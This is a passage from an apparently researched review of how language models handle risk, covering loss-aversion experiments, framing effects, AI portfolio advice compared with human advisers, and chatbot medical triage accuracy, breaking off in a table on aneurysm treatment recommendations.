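Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a similar test on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that can reason before answering. They offered it coin flips with various gains and losses, and fitted a straight line between the flips it accepted and the ones it rejected. The line's slope is λ, which is how much the gain must increase for the model to accept each extra dollar of possible loss. The intercept is the gain needed for the model to accept a flip even when the possible loss is close to zero.

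With reasoning on and no emotional prompt, Qwen3-4B showed little sign of loss aversion. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which many economists explain by loss aversion. The model did the opposite, setting selling prices below buying prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may teach them to quote fair prices instead of self-serving ones.

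The researchers then induced fear in two ways. They first prompted the model to act as a frightened person, and it rejected every gamble. λ can't be estimated from these results because the method needs both accepted and rejected bets. They also added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations, which had a milder effect that appeared mainly as an entry fee.

A fee and a higher λ have different consequences. If the fee were $3 and λ stayed at 1, the model would require a possible gain of $4 to risk $1, which looks like severe loss aversion, but only $103 to risk $100. If the fee stayed fixed as the stakes grew, it would hardly matter in a decision about a house or a pension.

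A model prompted to feel fear seems closer to acting afraid than to weighing outcomes differently. In one moral question, Tak and colleagues offered the model a choice between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three or five. With the fear prompt, the model chose to save one. It calculated that the other option saved more lives on average, but reasoned that someone afraid of uncertainty would avoid it. Caution alone would not explain this choice, because the uncertain option saved more lives in either case.

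The experiment shows that instructions about emotion can override the arithmetic, at least in a small model. Prompted anger pushed the same model the other way, towards gambles with the lower expected value. The experiment didn't test what happens when a user mentions being scared, which is different from asking the chatbot to act scared.

### Copying other people's caution

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models pick up loss aversion by imitating reports of human behaviour. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B whether they would accept each of six coin-flip bets, after telling them about a made-up experiment in which people had faced the same bets. In one version of the experiment, 60% of people refused to risk $5 for a chance of winning $6. In the other, 80% accepted that bet, and 65% accepted even when the possible loss was $6.

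After the loss-averse version, Qwen's average λ was 1.74. A chooser who accepts a loss of $3 but refuses one of $4 would score 1.75, almost exactly where the majority in the story drew the line. After the other version, Qwen scored about 0.93, which also matches the majority. GPT-4o moved less, to about 1.24 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the other.

The size of the made-up experiment made no detectable difference. The models imitated 43 people about as much as 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, because small samples are unreliable. But 43 people are enough to tell 40% acceptance from 80%, so a careful statistician would also have taken the small experiment seriously. Other people's choices don't affect what a coin flip pays, so it's odd that the models changed their answers at all.

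Another of their experiments is better evidence of shallow copying. The researchers invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't show which currency people like, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits afterwards, about as much as when people had chosen fewer Tenits over more Tanas. In its written answers, GPT-4o drew the mistaken conclusion every time.

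The researchers also gave the models real scientific papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of the meta-analysis that found 1.96, and was 1.04 after it read the abstract of the reanalysis that found 1.07. Qwen's λ moved only from 1.05 to 1.17. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to apply the paper's finding. The made-up experiment is better evidence because it didn't include that instruction.

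GPT-4o's loss aversion looks mostly copied, since the model showed almost none without the extra text and some after a few sentences were added. However, the researchers changed only the prompt, so their results can't show what models absorb in training. If models copied their training text just as readily, their λ should be near 2, because that figure appears throughout the research literature and in many popular books. The newer models that Marks and Vollberg tested have values far from that. Text in the prompt may influence models more than training text does, or later training in calculation may override what they learned from earlier text.

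This could matter for chatbots that search the web before answering, because an article about nervous investors might make their advice more cautious even if the user is not nervous. That is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was asking for advice. Asking the questions together may be an easy way to reduce the effect. When GPT-4o answered all six at once instead of one at a time, the made-up experiment changed its answers only where the gain and the loss were equal.

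### The same odds in different stories

Coin-flip bets state their gains and losses outright, but in ordinary prose the reader has to work out what counts as a loss. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) put the same odds into several stories and gave them to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, testing Claude both with and without extended reasoning. Each story offered three options with the same expected value: a certain half point, an even chance of one point, and a one-in-four chance of two points. Payne told each story once as an opportunity and once as a threat.

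| Story | Safe choices when told as an opportunity | Safe choices when told as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts fewer safe choices under threat. Choices in the championship and border dispute scenarios fit that prediction, those in the career scenario contradict it, and those in the other two hardly changed. Payne concludes that models acquire human biases along with language, and that different topics activate different biases.

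The largest shifts can be explained more simply, without loss aversion, because Payne changed the facts of these stories along with the wording. The championship game is tied in the opportunity version, while in the threat version the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. A guaranteed half point would win the tied game but wouldn't help a team 15 points behind, and GPT-4o gave roughly that reason for choosing the riskiest play when behind. A coach who cared only about winning would also switch plays between the two versions.

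The career story has the same problem. Its threat version mentions widespread layoffs and a declining industry, and the safe option is a guaranteed job in a stable field. Someone in that position may be less able to absorb a loss than someone with "an opportunity to significantly advance". So the models may have been responding sensibly to different circumstances, which would not be a framing effect.

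The border dispute is a fairer test because both versions share the same background and differ mainly in whether they stress territory under threat or territory to gain. The share of safe choices was still more than 40 percentage points lower in the threat version. When Payne ran the story in French, safe choices in the opportunity version dropped from 67.5% to 40.0%, while those in the threat version stayed at about 25%. A translation shouldn't change the facts, so wording probably matters here, although the evidence is limited to five model versions and one story.

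Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 runs, and Payne infers that the bias lies in the language of the stories. But the notation defined the value of an outcome as the number of points gained, which amounts to an instruction to be risk-neutral. Calling the options equal was therefore the correct answer, and it doesn't show what the models would prefer if left to decide.

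When Payne made the models pick one option anyway, they chose the guaranteed half point in every valid answer, whether or not the problem started from a loss. Marks and Vollberg observed the same tie-breaking.

### When a user describes a problem as a loss

A model can show no loss aversion in simple gambles and still change its choice when the story changes. GPT-4o scored 1.09 for loss aversion on Yechiam and Tarabeih's coin flips, but its choices shifted more than any other model's in Payne's championship story. It also took more risk in the threat version of the border dispute, although the facts barely changed.

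These findings are compatible because a story can affect the choice before λ has any effect, by suggesting what the person is trying to achieve or what will happen if they fail. A story can also settle the choice when comparing expected values doesn't produce a clear winner. Payne's options had equal expected values by design, so even a perfect calculator had to choose on some other basis. Real decisions are often close to a tie too, since people seldom know the odds precisely.

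Newer models may be harder to sway. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, only the pension fund story clearly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. Payne tested only older models, so his percentages are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do.

Someone whose $20,000 investment has fallen to $12,000 could ask a chatbot, "How do I get my $8,000 back?" or "What should I do with $12,000?" Getting back to $20,000 requires a gain of 67%, which no safe investment will deliver soon, so a model that pursues that goal may suggest something risky. Another model may treat the first question as a sign that the person can't afford to lose any more, and suggest a savings account. Payne found both reactions, with models taking more risk in the losing championship game and less in the declining industry.

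The user can check for this by asking both questions in separate conversations, with the same details about savings, income and when they will need the money. If the recommendations differ, the finances can't be the reason. If getting back to $20,000 does matter, perhaps because a tuition bill is due, it's better to say so than to leave the model to infer it from the word "back".

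## How much risk do models recommend to investors?

Most language models recommend safer portfolios to wealthy clients than professional advisers do. However, two recent models recommend that most ordinary savers hold more in stocks than they do now. A client's stated risk tolerance can affect the recommendation more than their age, income and savings combined.

### Ten wealthy clients, seven portfolios

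*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with human advisers. The study asked 190 private-banking advisers to read about ten fictional clients and choose one of seven portfolios for each. Portfolio 1 has 19% in stocks and Portfolio 7 has 86%. One client, Adam, is 45, runs a hedge fund and is worth about £8 million. He draws a salary of £125,000, spends at least £230,000 a year and plans to retire at 50. He never states how much risk he wants, so the adviser has to guess.

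GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then advised the same clients. In half the trials, the prompt also included a profile of one of the human advisers, including that adviser's own investments. The stock shares below are interpolations between the two portfolios nearest each average.

| Adviser | Average portfolio | Stocks, roughly | £100,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | 49% | £230,600 |
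| GPT-4o, client details only | 3.50 | 47% | £222,700 |
| Gemini, with adviser profile | 3.02 | 41% | £201,000 |
| GPT-4o, with adviser profile | 2.81 | 39% | £192,800 |
| Gemini, client details only | 2.53 | 36% | £181,900 |

The models also distinguished less between clients. When the human recommendation rose by one portfolio, GPT-4o's rose by about half a portfolio and Gemini's by a little over a third. Given only client details, GPT-4o never chose the riskiest portfolio in 1,900 answers, and Gemini never chose either of the two riskiest.

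Although the prompt told the models to disregard the adviser's profile, the profile made GPT-4o more cautious and Gemini less cautious. Gemini also became more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios when the profile described an adviser with risky investments of their own.

A later version of the study, in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, covers nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most were still more cautious than the advisers, but some newer models recommended more risk, and one GPT-5.2 configuration closely matched the spread of human recommendations. Newer models may therefore be becoming less cautious in portfolio advice, as they have in coin flips, but nine models are too few to establish a trend.

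The human average is a questionable standard. Advisers whose own portfolios were riskier were more likely to recommend the riskiest ones to clients. The advisers also reported that their real clients held, on average, only 28% in stocks and about a third in cash. Even the most cautious setup in the table recommended more stocks than that. Some of the cash may never have been meant for investment, but the portfolios advisers chose for a fictional client were clearly riskier than those their real clients held.

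### Where the £42,000 comes from

According to King's College London, £100,000 invested for 20 years could grow to £230,700 under the average human recommendation but only £189,100 under the most cautious AI configuration, a shortfall of about £42,000, or 18%.

The working paper gives a nearly identical figure for the human advisers and shows how to calculate it. Their average recommendation of 3.68 lies 68% of the way from Portfolio 3, with an expected return of 3.62% a year, to Portfolio 4, with 4.57%. That gives about 4.27% a year, which turns £100,000 into about £230,600 over 20 years. Ending with £189,100 requires about 3.24% a year, or 1.03 percentage points less. Moving down one portfolio lowers the expected return by about 1.07 points a year, so if the published study uses the same method, the most cautious configuration is less than one portfolio below the advisers.

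Human advisers usually charge for their advice, however. A typical fee of 1% a year cuts the human result to about £190,300, which is almost the same as the cautious AI result without a fee. Above 1.03%, the client of even the most cautious model ends up richer. (This compares only the portfolios, and ignores anything else an adviser does for the fee.)

The calculation assumes that returns are the same every year and much higher for stocks. From Portfolio 1 to Portfolio 7, the stock share rises by 67 percentage points and the expected return by about 6.4 points, which implies that stocks return nearly 10 points a year more than the assets they replace. If that gap were 5 points, the £42,000 would roughly halve.

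Baeckström and Matkovskyy also conclude that the extra caution gives investors little protection. In their working paper, moving from the safest portfolio to the riskiest adds only about 2 points of volatility over ten years. This conclusion is harder to accept, because they calculate volatility as if different assets moved independently, even though British and foreign stocks often fall together. If stocks have a volatility of 15% a year and all move together, the stocks alone would give Portfolio 7 a volatility of about 13% and Portfolio 1 about 3%.

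So a cautious client probably gets more safety for the lost return than the study suggests. Whether that safety is worth the lost return depends on the client's risk attitude, or how much they would pay to avoid a bad result. The £42,000 figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only expected wealth.

### How much weight does the risk answer carry?

An average portfolio doesn't show which facts about a client the adviser used. To find out, Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Each client had an age, income, savings, debts, an investment timeline, a risk tolerance from conservative to aggressive, and several other characteristics. Ross and Lo varied these almost independently so that they could separate a model's response to age, for example, from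 its response to income.

The researchers then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the advice from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. They squared each characteristic's share of the total contribution and added up the squares. The sum is 1 if the prediction depends on a single characteristic and 0.1 if it depends equally on ten. For GPT-4o's stock recommendations it was 0.78, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, which had an 88% share (0.88² ≈ 0.77).

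| Model | Weight of risk tolerance: stocks | Weight of risk tolerance: bonds | Stocks, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 63% |

(Ross and Lo's main text gives a range of 57 to 88% for most models and singles out GPT-5.4 as more balanced. Their appendix, which supplies the figures above, puts GPT-5.4 Mini slightly lower for stocks.)

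Web search didn't reliably help models tailor their advice to the client. With search, three models gave risk tolerance less weight in their stock advice, while GPT-5.4 Mini gave it more. Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients, possibly because it led them to the same current products.

A high concentration score is sometimes justified. When recommending tax-advantaged accounts, three models gave most of the weight to whether the client had an education goal. This was reasonable because the menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to someone with no education to pay for. The weights also depend on the sample of clients. If nearly every client answered "moderate" on risk, that answer could explain little of the variation in a model's recommendations, even if the model always followed it.

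### Is it wrong to follow the client's answer?

Ross and Lo argue that no sensible rule for choosing portfolios should depend almost entirely on a client's answer about risk tolerance. They add that the answer is unreliable, since people tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising. Under financial suitability standards, as they describe them, an adviser must assess both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which includes their resources, time horizon and need for ready cash. The standards don't prescribe what share of a portfolio should be in stocks, and Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers will disagree about it.

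In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg's team found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory, the standard account of how to trade return against risk.

The theory does support them in a simple case. Suppose an investor has constant relative risk aversion, no salary to come, and a choice between stocks and a safe asset. The best share to hold in stocks is then

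stock share = (expected stock return − safe return) / (ρ × variance of stock returns).

If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 18%, the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. An investor with ρ = 2 should then hold about 77% in stocks, and one with ρ = 5 about 31%. The formula doesn't include age, income or total savings, so an adviser who knew ρ could ignore them.

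The right share of savings to hold in stocks depends on future pay, even if the investor's attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose someone with ρ = 5 has $100,000 in savings and a very secure job whose future pay is worth $300,000 today. The formula applies to the full $400,000, and 31% of that is about $123,000. This is more than their savings, so all of the savings should go into stocks. At retirement, with no pay to come, the same person should hold only 31% of their savings in stocks.

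The defence therefore works best for clients who live entirely off their investments, and is weak for those who are still working or will need the money soon. An aggressive investor who needs a house deposit in two years may be willing to hold stocks but unable to afford a crash. Ross and Lo have the stronger argument, but their evidence consists of weights across a whole population, so it doesn't show how often a model recommended a portfolio with more risk than the individual client could afford.

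The legal standard may not apply to general-purpose chatbots. Ross and Lo note that American robo-advisers (automated investment services) owe clients a fiduciary duty. In Britain, general-purpose language models operate largely outside the Financial Conduct Authority's authorisation requirements, according to a July 2026 review for the regulator, which the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja describes in *Tutkimus* (2026). In a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers, a quarter trusted such models for financial advice, often without realising they would lack the complaint rights that come with regulated advice.

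### Following the advice for a lifetime

Ordinary users rarely supply a profile as complete as the ones Ross and Lo wrote. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only a third included a dollar amount. When asking how to invest, about 40% used a word related to risk preference, and the rest left the model to apply its default risk attitude.

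The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow a model's advice from age 22 to 89. For each year of a person's life, they picked a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's market returns and any change in pay or employment.

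People who followed GPT-5.2's advice held about 65% of their savings in stocks on average, mostly in diversified funds, and the share fell after age 45. Gemini 3 Flash's advice was similar. In the survey, a third of respondents held no stocks and the rest held about 40%, so following either model's advice would mean taking more investment risk for most respondents. Young adults were the exception, because GPT-5.2's advice to them was often to build an emergency fund first.

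Choukhmane and colleagues compared this advice with a life-cycle model, a mathematical account of how someone should save and invest when their pay, investment returns and lifespan are uncertain. The life-cycle model matched GPT-5.2's advice best with ρ = 5.2, and Gemini's with 5.1. Taken literally, a ρ of 5.2 is extreme. In the earlier job example, someone that risk-averse would take a sure salary of about $24,000 over the start-up's even chance of $120,000 or $20,000. Yet GPT-5.2 showed hardly any loss aversion in small bets, and 65% in stocks isn't a cautious portfolio.

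The figure of 5.2 is high partly because life-cycle theory recommends so much stock, especially for young workers with decades of pay ahead of them. In that theory, only a very risk-averse person would hold as many bonds as GPT-5.2 recommends. Even with that much risk aversion, the fit is poor between ages 25 and 45, when GPT-5.2 recommends less stock than the theory can explain. So the figure is better read as a measure of how far the advice departs from the theory than as GPT-5.2's attitude to risk.

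The advice departed from the theory in other ways too. GPT-5.2 nearly always recommended that retirees withdraw 4% of their savings a year or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb that almost nobody in the life-cycle model follows. Simulated people who lost their jobs and about half their income cut their spending by about half, even though they had savings to draw on. The life-cycle model could match the saving advice only for someone who values next year's spending about 4% more than this year's, whereas economists normally assume that people value it less.

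GPT-5.2's advice also let portfolios drift with the market. If someone has 60% in stocks and stock prices double while everything else stays flat, stocks become 75% of the portfolio. In the life-cycle model, the investor would sell some stock to restore the original balance, and real investors undo about half of the drift. People following GPT-5.2 undid almost none of it, probably because its advice usually covers where to put new savings, not what to do with existing ones. After a boom, they could therefore be taking more risk without having decided to.

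The researchers also tried a detailed "academic" prompt, which listed the person's full finances, gave expected returns and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. GPT-5.2's spending advice improved considerably, and withdrawals at or below 4% became rare. But its investment advice barely changed. Stock shares stayed broadly similar, the estimated ρ fell only to 4.7, and the portfolios drifted as much as before.

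### How can a cautious model follow the client so closely?

Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that GPT-4o was, on average across clients, more cautious than human advisers. Ross and Lo instead looked at what makes one client's portfolio differ from another's, and found that GPT-4o gave 88% of the weight to what clients said about risk.

An adviser could recommend 25%, 40%, 55% or 70% in stocks based only on how conservative or aggressive clients say they are. With equal numbers of each type, the average would be 47.5%, slightly more cautious than the human advisers' 49%, even though each recommendation depends entirely on the client's answer about risk.

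Another adviser might recommend 46%, 47%, 48% and 49% to the same four groups. The average is again 47.5%, and the risk answer again has all the weight, but changing that answer barely changes the recommendation. The swing, meaning the change in recommended stock share when only the client's risk answer changes, is 45 points for the first adviser and 3 for the second. Ross and Lo's weights would be the same for both advisers, so researchers have to measure the swing separately, by giving a model the same client with different risk answers.

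The clients also differed in whether they stated a risk tolerance. Ross and Lo's clients all did, but Adam did not, so the models had to infer his. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that the models rated the ten clients as less willing to take risk than the human advisers did. (These ratings need careful interpretation, because models tended to give lower scores to the clients whom humans scored higher, and a note in the paper mentions reversed scales.) A model that has to guess a user's risk tolerance will probably guess cautiously, and the user can probably replace much of that guess by stating one.

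### The same client, different portfolios

The choice of model can affect a client's risk as much as a real change in their circumstances. For the same ten clients, with no adviser profile, GPT-4o recommended holding about 11 percentage points more in stocks than Gemini 2 Flash-Lite did. Under Baeckström and Matkovskyy's return assumptions, that difference is worth about £41,000 per £100,000 over 20 years, nearly as much as the largest gap between humans and AI in the published study.

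Models disagree more on some financial questions than on others. Salkunrakentaja reports a study by Gianni Nicolini, Brenda Cude and Swarn Chatterjee, who gave seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, the same fictional cases. The platforms differed widely on how large an emergency fund should be, but most stayed close to the 4% rule for retirement withdrawals. One possible reason is that the withdrawal rule is a single number, while common advice on emergency funds gives a range, such as three to six months of expenses.

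The size of an emergency fund limits how much is left to invest. Suppose someone has $20,000 in savings and spends $2,500 a month. A three-month fund leaves $12,500 (62.5%) for stocks, while a six-month fund leaves $5,000 (25%). Two models that assess the client's risk tolerance identically could therefore recommend very different amounts of risk if they recommend different emergency funds.

GPT-5.2's advice also depends on who writes the request and how they write it. Choukhmane and colleagues ran their simulation with only women's requests, then with only men's, keeping market returns and changes in pay the same. Women's requests led to about 3.5 points less in stocks. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, so GPT-5.2 was changing its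 advice because of gender alone. Requests from people with low financial literacy led to about 2.4 points less in stocks than those from people with high literacy.

These gaps are much smaller than the differences between models, but they add up over a working life. By age 60, simulated women had about 4% less wealth than simulated men.

The stock share also doesn't measure how risky the stocks are. When GPT-5.2 recommended individual stocks or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, it put only 2 to 3% of savings into them. In *AI managed household portfolios*, by contrast, models built concentrated portfolios. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about twenty holdings, with 18 to 20% of the money in the chip company Nvidia, and Gemini's portfolios had a median of 4.5 stocks. A client with 50% in a global index fund and another with 50% in five companies have the same stock share, but the second could lose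 far more if one company failed.

Evidence from real investors is more reassuring. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth platform after it introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks to index funds. She estimates that better diversification raised their expected return by 0.43 percentage points on average at the same level of risk, and by about 1 point for those who had been least diversified. Investors would want that improvement whatever their attitude to risk.

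## What attitudes to risk show in medical and life-choice advice?

Language models often send people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily, and some also fail to send people with less obvious emergencies to hospital. These mistakes show an attitude to risk only once someone has decided how bad each one is. When patients state their values or fears, models adjust their treatment advice somewhat, though not always in the direction the patient might expect. The evidence on life choices is more limited and comes mostly from moral dilemmas, where models tend to favour doing nothing, which isn't the same as avoiding risk.

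### Too little care and too much

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose advice includes how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, or sorting of patients by urgency, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

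In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, usually a scheduled doctor's visit. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service drifts towards the middle of the scale of urgency, which could make the same system look reckless in emergencies and cautious in minor cases. The scale also limits the possible mistakes, since an adviser who misjudges an emergency can only be too relaxed, and one who misjudges a trivial complaint can only be too cautious.

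For half of the cases, physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. These cases better show whether the service favours more or less urgent care, because both answers are reasonable. It chose the less urgent answer 61% of the time, and 73% when the choice was between the emergency department and seeing a doctor within 48 hours. The service may have tolerated some risk of missing an emergency to avoid an unnecessary visit, or it may have rated an emergency as unlikely.

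The 52% rate of missed emergencies comes from only four written cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed none of the 128 versions of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

### How bad is each mistake?

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed these cases as decisions under uncertainty. They counted 64 emergency responses and 512 non-emergency ones. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the non-emergencies to the emergency department. Other models caught 94 to 100% of emergencies by default, but sent 12 to 28% of non-emergencies there.

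An adviser that caught every emergency but sent in 28% of the other patients would catch 33 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and cause about 92 more unnecessary visits, or 2.8 for each extra emergency caught. It would be the better adviser for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

That figure depends on how common emergencies are. In this test they make up one case in nine. If they made up one in 100, the same two error rates would mean about 35 unnecessary visits for each extra emergency caught. A hospital with a crowded emergency department might reasonably reject that trade, while a parent worried about a child might accept it.

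The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let p be the probability of an emergency, and let a missed emergency be M times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If an unnecessary visit counts as one unit of harm, staying at home has an average harm of p × M, and going to hospital has an average harm of 1 − p. The patient should go if p is greater than 1/(1 + M). This threshold is about 9% if M is 10, and 50% if M is 1.

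An adviser who keeps a patient at home may therefore have judged an emergency very unlikely, or may have judged it fairly likely but treated a missed emergency as not much worse than a wasted trip. The error looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the adviser's own estimate of p.

### Separating the odds from the costs

Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. A model that tends to switch from no to yes at a probability of 20% is acting as if M were 4. The researchers repeated this across 1,248 versions of the cases, with six models at three levels of reasoning each.

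All the models were good at ranking patients by urgency. In the main set of cases, each gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Judged by their own probabilities, the models also leaned towards safety by default, some moderately and others strongly. This is surprising because one of them, GPT-5-mini, reportedly powered ChatGPT Health when ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies.

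Poor calibration may explain part of this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, emergencies make up 20% of the cases it rates as 20% likely to be emergencies. Most of these models were poorly calibrated. If 60% of the cases a model rates at 20% are emergencies, a model that starts recommending emergency care at 20% seems cautious but leaves many people in danger at home. ChatGPT Health also had undisclosed instructions and settings, which Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce.

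Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without adding unnecessary visits. The researchers take this as evidence that an unstated preference against sending people to hospital caused many of the missed emergencies. But a change of preference alone should also have increased unnecessary visits, because the model would have sent in more people both with and without emergencies. The fact that they didn't increase suggests that the instruction also helped the model apply its own estimates more consistently.

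Models differed in how closely they followed the stated costs, which ranged from M = 0.01 to M = 100. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them with reasoning off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but less than instructed, especially at the extremes.

Even a well-measured M combines how bad the patient considers an outcome with how much they dislike uncertainty, so it isn't quite a measure of risk attitude. Suppose a patient considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a wasted trip, and considers both correct decisions equally good. If they are risk-neutral about these losses, they should go to hospital once the probability of an emergency reaches about 17%. If they follow Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², which gives extra weight to the worst case, they should go at about 10%.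 In the second case, their choices look the same as those of a risk-neutral patient with an M of about 8.6.

A model's stated confidence cannot be used as a probability. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 96% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed.

### Why some studies find only caution

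*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) found that models leaned much more clearly towards caution. The study gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real cases from people who had asked online whether and where to seek care, and repeated each case ten times. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of 450 answers, and 216 of those recommended more care than the person needed. Only 130 of the 450 answers concerned problems that needed no doctor, so at least 86 of those 216 must have sent someone to the emergency room who could have waited for an ordinary appointment.

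The mix of cases explains part of the pattern, because only two of the 45 were emergencies and the models had few chances to miss one. But they could have recommended too little care in the 30 cases that needed an ordinary appointment, and GPT-5.2 almost never did. So it either overestimated the danger or treated missed illness as much worse than an unnecessary visit. Kopka and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their results can't show which.

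They also tried to reduce the caution by asking a model the same question ten times and keeping the least urgent answer. This raised average accuracy by 4 percentage points. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, which amounts to setting M at 1. Someone who considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as other mistakes might be worse off with this method.

Other studies differ on the direction of the errors, probably because they used different cases. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies and recommended too much care for a kidney infection. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese cases, a model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for symptoms that required it.

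Comparing how often advisers recommend too little care and too much can help separate poor judgement from a different attitude to risk. If two advisers judge danger equally well, the more cautious one should miss fewer emergencies but recommend more unnecessary care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found a different pattern in answers about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 recommended too little care in 13.3% of answers and too much in 7.3%, compared with 4.7% and 5.3% for ChatGPT-5.5. Grok made both errors more often, although the difference in unnecessary care was too small to be statistically reliable. Its extra missed cases therefore look more like poor judgement than a bolder attitude to risk.

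### Advice that depends on a home test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave Ramaswamy's four emergency cases to six recent models and found that the share of missed emergencies depended heavily on the form of the answer. With the original prompt, the models missed 17%. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models missed 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

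Every free-text answer that counted as a miss recommended care within 48 hours. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring reduced this plan to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers from the study considered 20 safe.

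A conditional plan can be better than either fixed answer, whatever the adviser's attitude. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 30% and M is 10. Going to hospital immediately has an average cost of 0.7, and staying at home has an average cost of 3. If a quick home test catches 90% of emergencies and gives a false alarm for 10% of other people, following its result has an average cost of only 0.37. (This ignores the cost of the test and any harm from the delay.)

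Free text can also produce fewer misses. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 single-letter ones. So a triage rate from one format is weak evidence of how cautious a model is in ordinary conversation.

### Treat the aneurysm or watch it?

In many treatment decisions, both treating and waiting carry risks. An unruptured brain aneurysm, for example, is a weak, bulging section of an artery that may never burst but can kill if it does. Surgeons can clip it through an opening in the skull or fill it with coils through a blood vessel, but both procedures can also cause harm.

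Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave three models the records of 67 real patients with aneurysms. A specialist team had recommended treatment for 18 and observation for 49. The researchers described each case in four ways: a clinician's summary, a neutral account by the patient, the patient's account with an added fear of treatment, and the patient's account with an added fear of leaving the aneurysm alone. They asked each question five times and kept the majority answer. The table shows how many patients each model would treat, with the number of undecided cases in brackets.

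| Model | Clinician's summary | Neutral patient | Patient fears treatment | Patient fears no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 (1) | 32 |
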